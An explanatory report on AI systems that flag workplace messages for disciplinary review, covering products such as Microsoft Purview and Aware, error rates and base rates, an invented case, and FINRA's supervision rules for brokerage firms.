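# AI that flags employees' policy violations, and who decides what follows

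## The steps from an AI flag to a disciplinary decision

Employers use software to check what staff write, say and do at work against company policy. The software may search emails and chat messages for threats or leaked secrets, score the tone of a phone call, or compare an employee's log-ins and file downloads with the employee's usual pattern. When something resembles a breach, the software marks it with a *flag* for a person, the *investigator*, to examine. The investigator usually works in human resources (HR), compliance or the legal department, or, in a police force, in professional standards. Early tools matched keywords. Current ones also use classifiers, which learn a category such as harassment from examples, and large language models, which can read a long exchange and describe it in prose.

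Monitoring of this sort is common, at least in the United States. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports an OECD survey that asked managers about tools for uses such as monitoring the content or tone of conversations, calls and emails, and sanctioning poor performance. According to TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, the survey covered over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, and 55% of US firms monitor workers' conversations. Some of the tools are simple, so not all of these firms are necessarily using AI. The managers thought the tools often improved their decisions, but complained that accountability was unclear and that the tools' logic was hard to follow.

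Vendors usually assure customers that the model only flags violations and a human decides what follows. Microsoft, for instance, states that its message-screening product, Purview Communication Compliance, takes no action on a message until an investigator has reviewed it. In a June 2025 survey of 1,342 US managers, covered in Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025), 65% used AI at work, and nearly all of those consulted it on decisions about the people who reported to them. One in five said they let it decide without human input. Many were using general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and for raises as well as dismissals, so the survey is evidence that some managers are willing to hand decisions to AI, but it provides little evidence about what happens after a flag.

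### From data to appeal

Seven steps lie between an employee's message and a final outcome: collecting data, raising a flag, choosing which flags to review, assembling context, making a finding, choosing a consequence and hearing an appeal.

During collection, the employer chooses which channels and staff to cover and how long to keep records. Models transcribe speech, translate, and extract text from images. Material outside the chosen scope can neither produce a flag nor clear anyone. For example, if two colleagues set up a joke over lunch and finish it in chat, the chat log won't include the earlier conversation that could show it was a joke.

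A model typically scores each message or record, and the system flags everything above a set score, the *threshold*. A low threshold catches more breaches but also flags more innocent messages. People set the threshold, though often by accepting a vendor's default. Microsoft suggests that customers with too many alerts combine two classifiers, such as threat and profanity, so that a message must match both. A threat without profanity would then go unflagged. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested language models on a simulated company with three planted wrongdoers. A rule that required two separate warning signs before escalation also missed one of them, a careless employee whose only breach was leaving passwords and keys in shared code.

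Reviewers may not get to every flag. In a video promoting its data-security tools, Microsoft put the average at 66 new alerts a day and said nearly a third are never investigated. Microsoft's *Create communication compliance policies* explains that an employer can sort the queue by severity or send reviewers only a set percentage of matches. The employer can also have a second model sort the alerts. In the video, Microsoft's triage agent picks out 17 of 385 alerts as needing attention and leaves the rest available under other tabs. The presenter disagrees with one of the 17 because the outside recipient is a trusted partner, and the correction becomes a standing instruction to the agent, so one reviewer's judgement about one case affects which later cases people see. Ethisphere, a business-ethics company, accepts that AI may help to route cases but warns that it should not "quietly downgrade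 serious allegations".

*Context* is what the system shows the investigator along with the flag: surrounding messages, the policy at issue, past flags, and perhaps a summary. A model can gather this in seconds, but the investigator has to notice what is missing and find it, which may mean reading the whole thread or asking the people in it. Here too, defaults affect what the investigator sees. According to Microsoft's *Investigate and remediate Communication Compliance alerts*, a reviewer of a Teams chat first sees up to five messages on either side of the flagged one and can load up to twenty, while the AI summary of a single Teams message omits the surrounding conversation.

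A *finding* is the conclusion on whether a breach occurred. It requires facts, a reading of the policy and often a judgment about what the person meant. In Britain, the standard for this and later stages is the disciplinary code of practice issued by Acas (2015), the public body for workplace relations. Before deciding, the employer must establish the facts, tell the employee in writing what the allegation is, and hold a meeting where the employee can answer it. Where practicable, one person investigates and another runs the hearing. A model can match evidence to handbook rules, but that doesn't establish who was responsible. Flynt's simulation included a phone scam in which an attacker logged in through a colleague's account. The stronger models cleared the account holder, while the weaker ones detected the attack but misclassified its victim.

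The *consequence* is what the employer does to the employee, from coaching or a warning to suspension or dismissal. Under the Acas code, a first finding of misconduct usually brings a written warning and a further finding brings a final warning, though gross misconduct can justify immediate dismissal. Only a manager with the authority to dismiss should do so. A model might look up how the employer treated similar cases, propose a penalty and draft the letter. When the consequence is mild, it can be imposed in the same step as the finding. For example, Microsoft's product lets a reviewer send the employee a warning notice from a template without leaving the queue.

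The last step is the appeal, which under the Acas code should be heard, wherever possible, by a manager with no earlier part in the case. This protects the employee from a manager defending an earlier decision. It gives less protection against errors in the file, because a new manager who reads the same machine-written summary starts from the same mistake. Employment tribunals can raise an award by up to 25% if the employer unreasonably failed to follow the code. The code doesn't mention AI, but Acas (2026) has consulted on a replacement and asked whether it should address AI in disciplinary processes. HSF Kramer, a law firm, reports that the new code should take effect in 2027.

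### Four roles for the model

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate each to a different degree. For discipline, a model's possible roles can usefully be divided into flagging, summarising, recommending and deciding.

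An employee might write, "I'll kill him if he misses another deadline." A model that flags violations puts the message in a queue under the label "threat". A model that summarises might write that the employee threatened a colleague with violence, the second such incident in a month. A model that recommends adds a recommendation that the investigator uphold the case and issue a final warning. A model that decides sends the warning or locks the account, and a person learns of it afterwards, if at all.

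These roles are less separate than they look. The summary above already contains a finding, because "threatened a colleague" is a judgment about what the words meant. A recommendation that nobody ever rejects is in effect a decision. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes reviewers less likely to reject recommendations.

Practitioners mostly think AI should not recommend an outcome. A lawyer quoted by HR Dive says the investigator is the decision maker and cannot hand that role to a chatbot. In *The Human Oversight Imperative*, published by SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, Jacqueline Schafer says AI can organise and summarise evidence. She would not use it to judge credibility, make findings or decide discipline, even as a first pass, because "we will be influenced by the AI's suggestion". Her company, Clearbrief, sells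 AI for writing investigation reports, so it has a commercial interest in a limit that still allows its own product. Summaries need checking too. In the article's example, an investigator cites seven inappropriate emails by a manager, but the AI tool has misidentified two of them, so the finding rests partly on the tool's error even though the tool recommended nothing.

### Who gets looked at

Even a model that only flags violations determines whose conduct a person examines. Strydom (2026) makes this point in *When AI Screens People Out, It Is Making a Decision*, using the example of a law firm's intake assistant. A caller was dismissed 80 days ago and faces a 90-day limit for raising a grievance. The assistant answers "not a fit", and no lawyer hears of the call. Software meant to do admin has made the most important legal judgement in the exchange. Strydom adds that a human check is a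 weak safeguard if the tool controls what triggers it.

A flagging system mostly harms the innocent people it flags, unlike the intake assistant, which harms the people it screens out. The violations it misses still matter, because under the Acas code employers should act consistently. Microsoft's classifiers cover twelve languages, so an employee who swears in one of them may face a warning while a colleague who swears in any other language does not. The investigator sees only the queue of flagged cases and has no way of noticing the inconsistency.

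Every investigation starts with something that singles out an employee, such as a complaint, a tip or an AI flag, and a review is not a punishment. But an investigator can ask a complainant what happened and why they came forward, which is harder to do with a score. Even if no punishment follows, a stranger has read the employee's messages, and the flag may stay on file. Microsoft's product shows reviewers a user's earlier policy matches, so a past flag can affect how they see the next one.

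### A worked example

How much harm this does depends on how many flags are wrong. In an invented example, staff at a large company send 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 breach policy, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. A detector catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages.

The detector therefore raises 90 true flags. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent messages, which makes 9,999 *false positives*, or flags on conduct that broke no policy. *Precision* is the share of flags that mark real breaches, here 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*, precision equals *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When breaches are rare, false positives far outnumber true flags, and a better detection rate barely raises precision.

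If human investigators then uphold every true flag and correctly dismiss 95% of the 9,999 false ones, they still wrongly uphold the other 5%. Roughly 500 of the 590 cases they uphold therefore concern innocent messages.

| Change to the example | Precision | True flags upheld | False flags upheld | Innocent share of upheld cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 90 | 500 | 85% |
| Only 10 breaches in the million messages | 0.09% | 9 | 500 | 98% |
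| Tired reviewers uphold 20% of false flags | 0.9% | 90 | 2,000 | 96% |
| Tired reviewers miss half the true flags | 0.9% | 45 | 500 | 92% |
| Careful reviewers uphold 1% of false flags | 0.9% | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent messages | 8.3% | 90 | 50 | 36% |

Reviewers could easily tire, since checking all 10,089 flags at two minutes each would take one person more than eight working weeks. Reviewing a random tenth would reduce the work but not change the proportions of true and false flags. For only one in ten of the employees found in violation to be innocent, reviewers could wrongly uphold only about one false flag in a thousand. Appeals would help, but if every innocent employee appealed and managers corrected four errors in five, 100 wrong findings would remain beside the 90 right ones.

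In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer network with a million log records and two break-ins a day. Even a detector that caught every break-in could wrongly flag only about 1 record in 100,000 if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. Axelsson worried that staff would stop believing the alarms, and cited studies of industrial plants in which operators lost faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. Reviewers in a disciplinary process who lose faith in the flags let real breaches through, while those who approve every flag cause employees to be wrongly disciplined.

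Real systems may do far better or worse than the invented one, and readers can't tell which from an overall accuracy figure. In Flynt's simulation, two models with equal accuracy in their final verdicts had false positive rates of 2.1% and 81.3%. One escalated 3 employees and the other 41. About 1 in 27 records in the simulation was a real trace of wrongdoing, which is likely a far higher share than in most employers' messages.

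So a person can review every flag and clear nearly all the false ones, and most of the findings they sign can still be wrong. For the decision to be the investigator's own, they need at least some information beyond what the model selected, the time and competence to weigh it, and the authority to drop the case. Data protection law has its own test, which courts have begun to apply. An employer can also make a rough check by counting how often its investigators reject a flag. At a precision of 0.9%, an investigator who got every case right would reject more than 99 of every 100 flags.

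## Aware and Microsoft Purview, which screen workplace messages for investigators

Aware and Microsoft Purview Communication Compliance both search employees' messages for possible policy violations and show an investigator part of the conversation around each flagged message. Both companies say people make the decisions. Their help pages show which decisions people make and which the software, or the person who configured it, has already made.

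### Aware's account of who decides

Aware, founded in 2017 in Columbus, Ohio, makes software that copies and stores conversations from services such as Slack, Teams and Zoom. CNBC reported in February 2024 that large employers were using it. HR Grapevine's *Starbucks, Walmart, & AstraZeneca all using AI to monitor employee messaging* (2024), which relays that report, also names Delta Air Lines, T-Mobile and Nestlé as customers. The list doesn't show that any of them disciplined staff because of a flag, since Aware sells several tools, some of which report only on groups.

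Jeff Schumann, Aware's co-founder and then chief executive, said that humans ultimately control all the pertinent information and decision-making, according to The Hustle's *How companies are using AI to spy on Slack*. Critics in the same article worried that employees might not be able to defend themselves.

An employee's exposure depends partly on which tool the employer uses. Aware's analytics report the mood and "toxicity" of groups, using anonymised data. TechSpot's *Real-time, AI monitoring at work* explains that an employer can add tags for job role, age or gender to compare how different departments or age groups react to a new policy. Unless the tool hides small groups, these tags could reveal the identity of someone like the only woman in a team of six. A separate tool, eDiscovery, can identify individuals. The employer defines what counts as "extreme risk" and nominates people,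 such as HR representatives or senior leaders, who can find out which employees broke an extreme risk policy.

Employers can remove this kind of anonymity whenever they want. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*, a literature review by Gelman, Hastings and colleagues (2026), describes how Barclays introduced software that measured how long staff spent at their desks. At first managers saw only anonymised figures, but the bank later extended the tool to track individuals.

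Mimecast, an email security company, bought Aware in August 2024 (SiliconANGLE, *Mimecast acquires Aware to enhance security and compliance in workplace collaboration tools*, 2024). Aware is now three applications: Signal raises flags, Search & Discover searches the archive, and Spotlight reports on groups. In February, Mimecast (2026) moved them into the governance and compliance menu of its main console. According to Mimecast's *Find your needle in the haystack*, the archive now includes employees' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, if the employer has the enterprise version, and the company plans to add ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. An investigator may therefore read what an employee asked a chatbot as well as what they wrote to colleagues.

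### Rules that flag, coach and delete

A customer builds a Signal rule by combining conditions. In an undated guide, Aware describes a "toxic speech" model that sorts messages into four categories. "Inappropriate" means harsh language or profanity, "offensive" means inappropriate language aimed at a person or group, and "hate" means offensive language that also shows bias against a characteristic such as race or disability. All other messages are "healthy". Another model grades sentiment from very positive to very negative. The customer can combine either model with a list of keywords in a rule.

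Some of the guide's sample rules cover conduct that most handbooks forbid, such as bullying someone about their appearance, but others don't. "Potential Disgruntled Employee" flags messages that mention salary or layoffs and contain toxic language or negative sentiment. "Leadership Shaming or Gossip" does the same for messages that mention executives' names. A version of the salary rule appears under the heading "Labor Relations" in Mimecast's *Aware*, a help page on Signal's conditions. Mimecast says its purpose there is to learn how hourly staff feel about their pay and to help prevent burnout.

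An employee who writes "I can't live on this salary" has broken no policy, and US labour law protects many private-sector workers who discuss pay with each other. Even if the model classified every such message correctly, every flag would still be a false positive, because the rule describes a mood, which isn't a policy violation.

One of the guide's examples shows how much applying a rule can depend on interpretation. A manager announces a plan for returning to the office that follows public health guidelines. An employee replies that leadership should have involved the people affected, and refuses to come back if the whole team does, because one named colleague has no awareness of personal space and another "is sick every other day". Aware presents the reply as a message that could harm the organisation's reputation or culture if nobody addresses it. The reply is rude about two colleagues,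 but it is also a complaint about infection risk at work, and an investigator who read it that way might open a different kind of case.

The language condition raises a similar problem. Aware's guide lists twelve languages, plus an "other" option for staff who use a language the customer does not permit. According to the guide, use of an unexpected language "tends to be an anomaly" and needs further examination. Two colleagues who chat in Tagalog because it is their first language could therefore be flagged before anyone knows what they said. Holland, in *Mimecast Governance, Compliance & Insights (GCI)*, announced a feature that translates a whole flagged conversation in place, so reviewers can now read it. Sarcasm and slang often translate badly, so a translated conversation needs careful reading even when it seems fluent.

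By default, a match creates an event for someone to review, but Aware's customers can also attach actions to a rule, including coaching the employee and deleting the message. The product's marketplace listing, Slack's *Aware*, describes these as actions the software can trigger automatically "based on predefined criteria". So Schumann's description of the division of labour fits the default but not every configuration. When a rule coaches or deletes automatically, a person has decided in advance how to handle a category of messages, without having read the one in question.

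Automatic deletion is sensible for some categories. A password posted in a public channel does more harm the longer it stays there, and deleting a message by mistake does little harm. Aware's guide suggests that customers who automate such deletions use the strictest confidence setting. Coaching is different because it tells an employee that they did something wrong. If the message was a joke, the employee has received a mild consequence without anyone having found that they violated a policy.

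### Purview from policy to closure

Microsoft's product has the same basic parts, and its documentation describes the reviewer's work more fully. *Understand the Communication Compliance workflow* divides the process into configuring, investigating and remediating.

An administrator writes a policy that sets whose messages the software scans, which classifiers or keywords it applies, and who reviews the results. Templates supply starting values. The sensitive-information template covers email, Teams and the social network Viva Engage, and Microsoft sets its review percentage at 10%. Scanning starts about an hour after the administrator creates the policy and then repeats hourly. By the time a flag appears, the recipient has often read the message and perhaps sent a reply, which may be the best evidence of how they took it.

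Employees can also report Teams messages. Microsoft now runs content safety classifiers on the reported messages and shows the reviewer a severity label if one of them flags the message. Administrators cannot turn this off. The classifiers may not flag a message that humiliates someone in polite language, and the missing label would be conspicuous to the reviewer.

When a message matches, the software raises an alert and ranks it by severity. The reviewer sees pseudonyms instead of usernames unless the employer has changed the default. Microsoft describes the pseudonyms as part of its privacy design, along with audit logs and a requirement that an administrator opt in each investigator. A banner shows which classifier or type of sensitive information flagged the message, and the software highlights the words that matched.

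Pseudonyms make it harder for a reviewer to go easy on a friend or treat someone with a foreign name more harshly. But they can also hide that the sender manages the recipient, which is often what distinguishes bullying from banter.

The reviewer can then resolve the alert, tag the message, notify the sender, escalate the case or remove the message from Teams. In Microsoft's *Describe communication compliance*, "human investigators" take these actions.

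The table sets out what an investigator receives from each product, and what it leaves open.

| Context | Microsoft Purview | Aware, now Mimecast | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message | Text with matched words highlighted, including text in images | Text and files, with edited and deleted versions | Tone of voice, and how the recipient took it |
| The conversation | Up to five Teams messages on either side at first, and up to twenty on request | Surrounding messages, with complete threads in Search & Discover | Anything said aloud or on a service the employer doesn't capture |
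| The people | Pseudonyms by default | Participants, including those who wrote nothing | How well they know each other and what they usually joke about |
| The reason for the flag | The classifier or information type that matched | The conditions in the customer's rule | Whether the conduct breaks a policy |
| The past | The user's earlier policy matches | Results of a search by author | Whether the earlier flags were correct |
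| The summary | An AI summary that, for a single Teams message, omits the surrounding chat | AI answers with source messages, drawn from the investigator's own search | Whatever the model did not read |

### An invented message, from flag to closure

Suppose Dana leads a sales team and Ravi works for her. On Tuesday she writes to him on Teams, "Try that again on Thursday and you're finished." Their employer uses Purview with a threat classifier, and the next hourly scan generates a high-severity alert for the message.

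The reviewer, Tom, sees two pseudonyms and a banner that names the classifier. The AI summary, "The sender warns the recipient of serious consequences if they repeat an action", is accurate. Tom opens the five messages on either side, which are about slides that Ravi sent late to a client. The next set is due on Thursday. The sender has two earlier matches, both for swearing. Everything on the screen now suggests that the sender is threatening a colleague's job over late slides.

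Tom could send the standard warning notice and close the alert in two minutes, but he escalates it to an HR investigator who has permission to see the names. She first speaks to a colleague who sat with Dana and Ravi that morning. The colleague remembers Ravi boasting that he had beaten Dana at the office quiz last week and would do it again on Thursday. Ravi separately gives the same account and says he laughed at the message.

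This doesn't quite settle the matter, because Ravi depends on Dana for his bonus and may not feel free to complain. The investigator asks him and two others on the team how Dana behaves when work goes wrong. None of them describes anything worse than swearing at a printer. The investigator finds no breach, closes the case and records the reason, so that a reviewer who sees a fourth match next year won't count this one against Dana.

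The ten surrounding messages made the wrong reading more convincing because the slides and the quiz happened to fall on the same day. Loading more of the chat would not have helped, since Ravi made his boast aloud. The opposite mistake is just as possible, because a real threat about the slides could have passed for a joke if the chat had been full of jokes about the quiz.

If automatic coaching had been switched on in a product like Aware, Dana might have received a reminder about respectful language before Tom saw anything. She would probably have shrugged it off, but an employee on a final warning might not have.

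### How context can suggest a verdict

Vendors argue that context protects employees from hasty judgements. Mimecast's *Keep Collaboration Secure and Compliant* invites customers to "understand intent" from surrounding messages, files, participants and deleted text. In a datasheet offered to UK public bodies, Mimecast (2024) promises complete threads for HR investigations. The argument has considerable merit. An investigator who can read a whole thread is less likely to punish someone for one line of it, and a log of edits might show that the sender reconsidered a remark within seconds.

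Someone has to choose which messages to show as context, and that choice can favour one interpretation. In its list of pending items, Purview groups the messages in a Teams channel that match a policy and leaves out the rest. If an employee swears five times in a month of otherwise civil messages, the reviewer sees those five messages in a row. The reviewer can open the rest of the conversation in another view, but will already have formed an impression.

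The order of messages also matters, because reviewers start with the highest severity and read each message knowing that the software rated it among the worst of the day. Microsoft describes an older version of the dashboard that also lists the users with the most policy matches. That count doesn't measure misconduct, since someone who sends 200 messages a day can collect matches faster than someone who sends 20 and behaves worse.

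A label can also influence how a reviewer reads a message. The banner that names the classifier is useful because a reviewer who knows the software suspected a threat can check whether the message was one, but it also makes "threat" the first interpretation they consider. If an event carries the name of its rule, an investigator who opens one titled "Leadership Shaming or Gossip" starts from a description of the offence. Microsoft refers to "potentially inappropriate" conduct in its training material, but on its sales page it promises customers that they can "remove incriminating messages", as if a flag already established wrongdoing.

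These are design features, and the product pages include no measurements of how often they change a reviewer's decision. An employer could easily test this by hiding the severity label and the user's history from half its reviewers, giving both halves the same cases, and comparing how many flags each half rejects.

### Summaries and first drafts

An AI summary influences the investigator more than a label does, because the investigator can read it instead of the messages. Mimecast's assistant, Ask, answers questions about a set of messages. A disciplinary case often depends entirely on why somebody wrote a message, and Mimecast promises in *Aware 2.0* that Ask and its companion summaries will let users answer the "why" behind the data and "tell a holistic story".

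As safeguards, Ask shows the source messages and how many of them the answer is based on. One customer noticed from this number that Ask had looked at only 20 of 10,000 emails, or 0.2%, and complained in the comments under the help page. Mimecast replied that Ask could not yet read more because the email feature was still in beta. Without the number, the customer might have thought the answer summarized the whole set.

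Ask works only on data that the investigator has already searched for, so it could miss relevant evidence even if it read all of that data. If an investigator searches for Dana's messages containing "finished", Ask will give a well-sourced answer about those messages but won't mention the quiz. Ask also suggests follow-up questions, which a language model generates from themes in the same data, so leaving the quiz out of the search affects those questions too.

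According to the SHRM article, Jacqueline Schafer's company, Clearbrief, builds its report-writing tool around her rule that AI should not take a first pass at deciding the outcome. AI may still look up the relevant handbook provisions. The tool links each statement to a page of evidence and scores how well the evidence supports it. Where the report needs a judgement, the tool leaves a brightly highlighted gap for a person to fill. Schafer would also keep AI out of interviews, because people giving testimony need to feel that another person is listening.

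*AI in HR Investigations*, an article by the US law firm Baker Donelson, lists drawing conclusions, recommending action and drafting the outcome letter among the tasks AI can do in an investigation. It calls human oversight the most important safeguard and recommends parallel tests, in which a person and an AI tool do the same task and someone compares the results.

The disagreement is about whether checking a conclusion is as good as reaching one. For facts it often is. An investigator who doubts that Dana sent a message can click the link and look. But no link can show whether someone is credible or what they intended, so an investigator given a conclusion about either can check only whether it sounds reasonable, and language models are good at sounding reasonable. That makes Schafer's position the stronger one, although it is harder to apply than it looks. Investigators can use links to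 catch a misquoted email, but not to find a relevant email that the tool left out. And when a tool places the handbook's clause on threats beside Dana's message, it is in practice proposing that Dana be charged with making a threat.

Newer products have the model do more of the investigation. *Proofpoint expands AI investigations into Microsoft 365* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an AI investigator, sold by Mimecast's competitor Proofpoint, that retrieves emails, Teams messages and files as an inquiry develops. The connection to Microsoft's services was due in the last quarter of 2026. Such retrieval could help an accused employee if the tool looks for innocent explanations as diligently as for further breaches. It also means that software chooses the evidence at each step of the inquiry, not only at the start.

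In March 2026, Mimecast announced an agent for security teams that summarises findings and recommends actions, along with security policies that adjust to each user's risk level. Employees rated high-risk "receive tighter controls instantly". These tools deal with security incidents, not HR complaints, but employees may see little difference between the two if they suddenly can't open a shared folder.

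### Tools that claim to detect bullying managers

Several vendors now say that language models can find misconduct that keyword filters miss. Dunham (2026) reports in *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?* that Smarsh and Global Relay are among the vendors selling such tools to employers. The software scans emails, chats and meeting transcripts for signs of bullying and harassment, and analyzes tone and recurring patterns across thousands of conversations.

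Screening messages can help investigators identify bullying, which is usually a pattern that each victim sees only in part. Christopher To, who teaches human resource management at Rutgers University, told Dunham that software can follow a manager's messages across years and several subordinates, including exchanges that nobody else witnesses. A complaint from one employee rarely comes with that evidence. In the invented case, the investigator would have learned more from comparing how Dana writes to everyone in her team than from reading ten messages about slides.

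To has reservations because the software misses whatever happens in person and lacks context for what it does scan. Harsh words in a chat might come from a manager setting a legitimate boundary or joking with someone they know well. He compares relying on the software to judging a film from a few scenes, and would use its output to sort cases but not to establish what happened. A manager who knows that the company scans messages can also bully people by telephone instead, and their clean message record might even count in their favour.

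The same software can also work against the people it is supposed to protect. If an employee writes to a colleague that a named executive "is a bully and makes me dread Mondays", the message meets both conditions of Aware's "Leadership Shaming or Gossip" rule. Whether the company then investigates the executive or the employee depends on who wrote the rule and who reviews flagged messages, and those reviewers may include senior leaders.

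Employees' trust therefore depends on more than accuracy. Robert Hurley, who studies organisational trust at Fordham University, told Dunham that staff in a high-trust company may believe monitoring is for their benefit, while staff elsewhere see it as Big Brother. He advises leaders to explain the system face to face and, ideally, involve employees in designing it. Many employers have not done this. More than a third of respondents to a Glassdoor survey, cited by HR Dive, weren't sure whether their employer monitored them.

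To also urges HR leaders to ask vendors for false positive and false negative rates, preferably verified by an outsider, and to check how the tool performs across protected groups. Mimecast's published figures for Aware don't provide this information. Its help page gives 92% accuracy for the model that detects computer code. A Mimecast brochure compares Aware's sentiment model with Google's and Microsoft's by the percentage of 12,573 labelled items each predicted correctly. Neither figure measures how often the software mistakes an innocent message for harassment or a threat, and an overall percentage can't show whether the mistakes fall mostly on speakers of one dialect.

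Mimecast's *Improve internal investigations* puts the share of workplace chat messages that are "non-compliant, inappropriate or toxic" at 10%. If an employee sends 50 messages a day, about five would fall into this category at that rate. No employer could investigate that many messages, and few would want to. Either the category includes a lot of ordinary grumbling and swearing, or many of the classifications are wrong. Gelman and colleagues warn that excessive alerts may obscure the ones that matter, and recommend tuning the tools to relevant behaviour.

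An employer can measure the software's error rate on its own messages without waiting for the vendor. It would draw a random sample of flagged and unflagged messages, remove the scores and labels, and have trained reviewers judge each one against the written policy, with enough of the conversation to judge fairly. The unflagged messages would reveal any violations the software missed. Comparing the results by language, and by group where the law allows, would show whose messages the software gets wrong more often.

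## Brokerage firms, where rules say what reviewing a message means

The employers described so far chose to screen their staff's messages, but US brokerage firms are required to supervise theirs. They are accountable for this supervision to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that writes rules for its member firms and fines those that break them. Supervision is meant to protect investors from a broker who might promise returns that nobody can guarantee, hide a complaint, or sell an investment the firm never approved. The evidence is often in an email. FINRA's current supervision rule, Rule 3110, took effect in December 2014. Unlike a product manual, it sets out what a person must do before a message counts as reviewed.

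### What the rule requires of a reviewer

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires each firm to have written procedures for reviewing correspondence and internal messages related to its securities or investment banking business. Reviewers of correspondence must identify customer complaints, instructions, and anything involving customers' money or securities. A registered principal, a supervisor qualified and registered with FINRA for that role, must conduct the reviews. Firms don't have to read everything, and beyond the listed subjects they can decide how much to review based on risk. But a firm that lets some correspondence go out unread must train its staff in the procedures and check that they follow them.

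For every review, the firm must record the reviewer, the message, the date, and what it did about any significant regulatory issue the reviewer found. The rule also states that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". A log of opened messages is therefore not enough, since a reviewer could open 300 in an hour without reading any.

Under the standard, though, a reviewer who finds no issue with a message doesn't have to record why they cleared it. A principal who spends ten minutes on an email can leave the same record as one who clicks "compliant" after a second, and an inspector would have to reread the email to tell the two reviews apart.

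Principals may delegate parts of the work to people who are not registered, but they remain "ultimately responsible" for all necessary reviews. They must take reasonable steps to ensure the delegates do the work properly, and should keep evidence of their own oversight. The rule doesn't prescribe a method for this oversight. For example, a principal whose assistants clear 500 flags a week might reread 25 of them, note any she would have escalated, and retrain whoever missed them.

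The rule refers to delegating review to "persons", so on a plain reading a language model cannot stand in for the reviewer. The harder case is a message that a model scored as harmless and nobody opened. The firm could argue that it used the model to choose, based on risk, which messages a principal should read. But the rule requires the firm to identify customer complaints, and if the message contained one, the firm would have relied on the model to identify it.

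Rule 3110 also deals with conflicts of interest. Supervisors may not supervise their own activities, or report to the people they supervise, unless the firm's size or their seniority makes this unavoidable and the firm documents why. The firm must also guard against leniency towards employees who bring in a lot of revenue. In its June disciplinary report, FINRA (2026) said that MCAP, a New York firm, let certain principals review their own electronic communications. Thousands of messages went without a reasonable review over about seven years. FINRA fined the firm $125,000 for this and other supervisory failures.

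These provisions protect investors from a careless or compromised reviewer, but they do little for the employee under review. Rule 3110 gives that employee no right to learn of a flag or to answer it. Disciplinary standards such as the Acas code, and the European and Californian rules on human review, focus instead on the person affected by the decision.

### From word lists to language models

Firms traditionally chose messages for review by matching emails against a lexicon, a list of suspicious words and phrases, and by drawing random samples to catch what the list missed. Wilson-Davis, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, used both methods in 2013. According to BrokeAndBroker's *Sonny Corleone At the Toll Booth*, the firm's president, who was also its chief compliance officer, read 100 random emails one week and the matches for 24 search terms the next. FINRA found this unreasonable because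 it considered the sample too small and some of the terms too general.

Random samples are poor at finding rare events. If one message in 10,000 breaches policy, as in the earlier invented example, a weekly sample of 100 would include a breach about once every two years. Lexicons can also miss a lot, especially outside the setting they were written for. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Censures Firm for Unreported Call-Center Complaints* describes a broker that searched more than 220,000 customer survey responses with a lexicon originally built for another purpose. It told FINRA about 2,423 complaints and left out over 1,600, about 40% of the total. Some of the missing complaints came from customers who couldn't access their money.

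A lexicon containing "guarantee" flags "I guarantee you'll double your money", but it also flags "past returns do not guarantee future results", which may appear at the foot of every email the firm sends. It misses "you can't lose on this one". A classifier trained on examples of breaches and acceptable messages can learn to separate the first sentence from the second and may catch the third. A language model can also read the rest of the thread, where the client might have written that this was her retirement money. Better models could therefore reduce both false positives and missed breaches. But a classifier trained on reviewers' past decisions will also learn their mistakes. If reviewers habitually passed exaggerated sales emails, the classifier would learn to pass similar ones.

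Brokerage firms are adopting generative AI quickly, but it is less clear how many use it for surveillance. A quarter of FINRA's members now report using generative AI for some purpose, twice the share of a year earlier, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. The most common use FINRA has found among its members is summarising documents and extracting information from them.

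The number of messages explains much of the appeal. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, found that large firms retain as many as 28 million communications on a single weekday, according to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Overhaul Communications Retention Rules*. SIFMA was arguing for lighter record-keeping rules, so it had an interest in showing a large burden, and firms don't necessarily screen everything they keep. Still, if software flagged one in a thousand of those messages, reviewers would face 28,000 flags a day, which at two minutes each is full-time work for about 117 people.

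Counts of alerts come mostly from settlements over customers' trading, where the same problem arises. FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $700k fine on TradeStation Securities* reports that TradeStation's software raised over 100,000 alerts between 2016 and 2019, about 100 each trading day. Two or three analysts with other duties did most of the reviewing. Some alerts were false positives.

### What FINRA has said about generative AI

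FINRA allows firms to use generative AI in supervision but still holds them responsible for the result. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, has a separate section on the technology, which Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes as a substantial expansion of the previous year's treatment. Another law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025), says FINRA expects firms to adapt their written supervisory procedures to the technology they use.

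FINRA's *GenAI* says that a firm relying on generative AI for supervision "may consider" the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy in its policies. It also suggests keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model the firm used and when, and having people regularly check outputs for errors and bias. These records would help an employee who disputes a flag, because a vendor may have replaced the model by the time anyone asks why it raised the flag. But all of these measures are suggestions, and a firm could reasonably decide to do less.

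In July 2026, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) went further, stating that generative AI tools can be part of a reasonable supervisory system for communications with the public if firms vet, test and monitor the tools. The notice proposes changes to a different rule, Rule 2210, under which a principal must approve most written material for more than 25 retail customers before the firm uses it. Some commenters had told FINRA that this requirement is hard to reconcile with extensive use of AI to review and approve communications. Under the proposal, firms would decide by risk which material needs advance approval, and would remain fully responsible for all of it.

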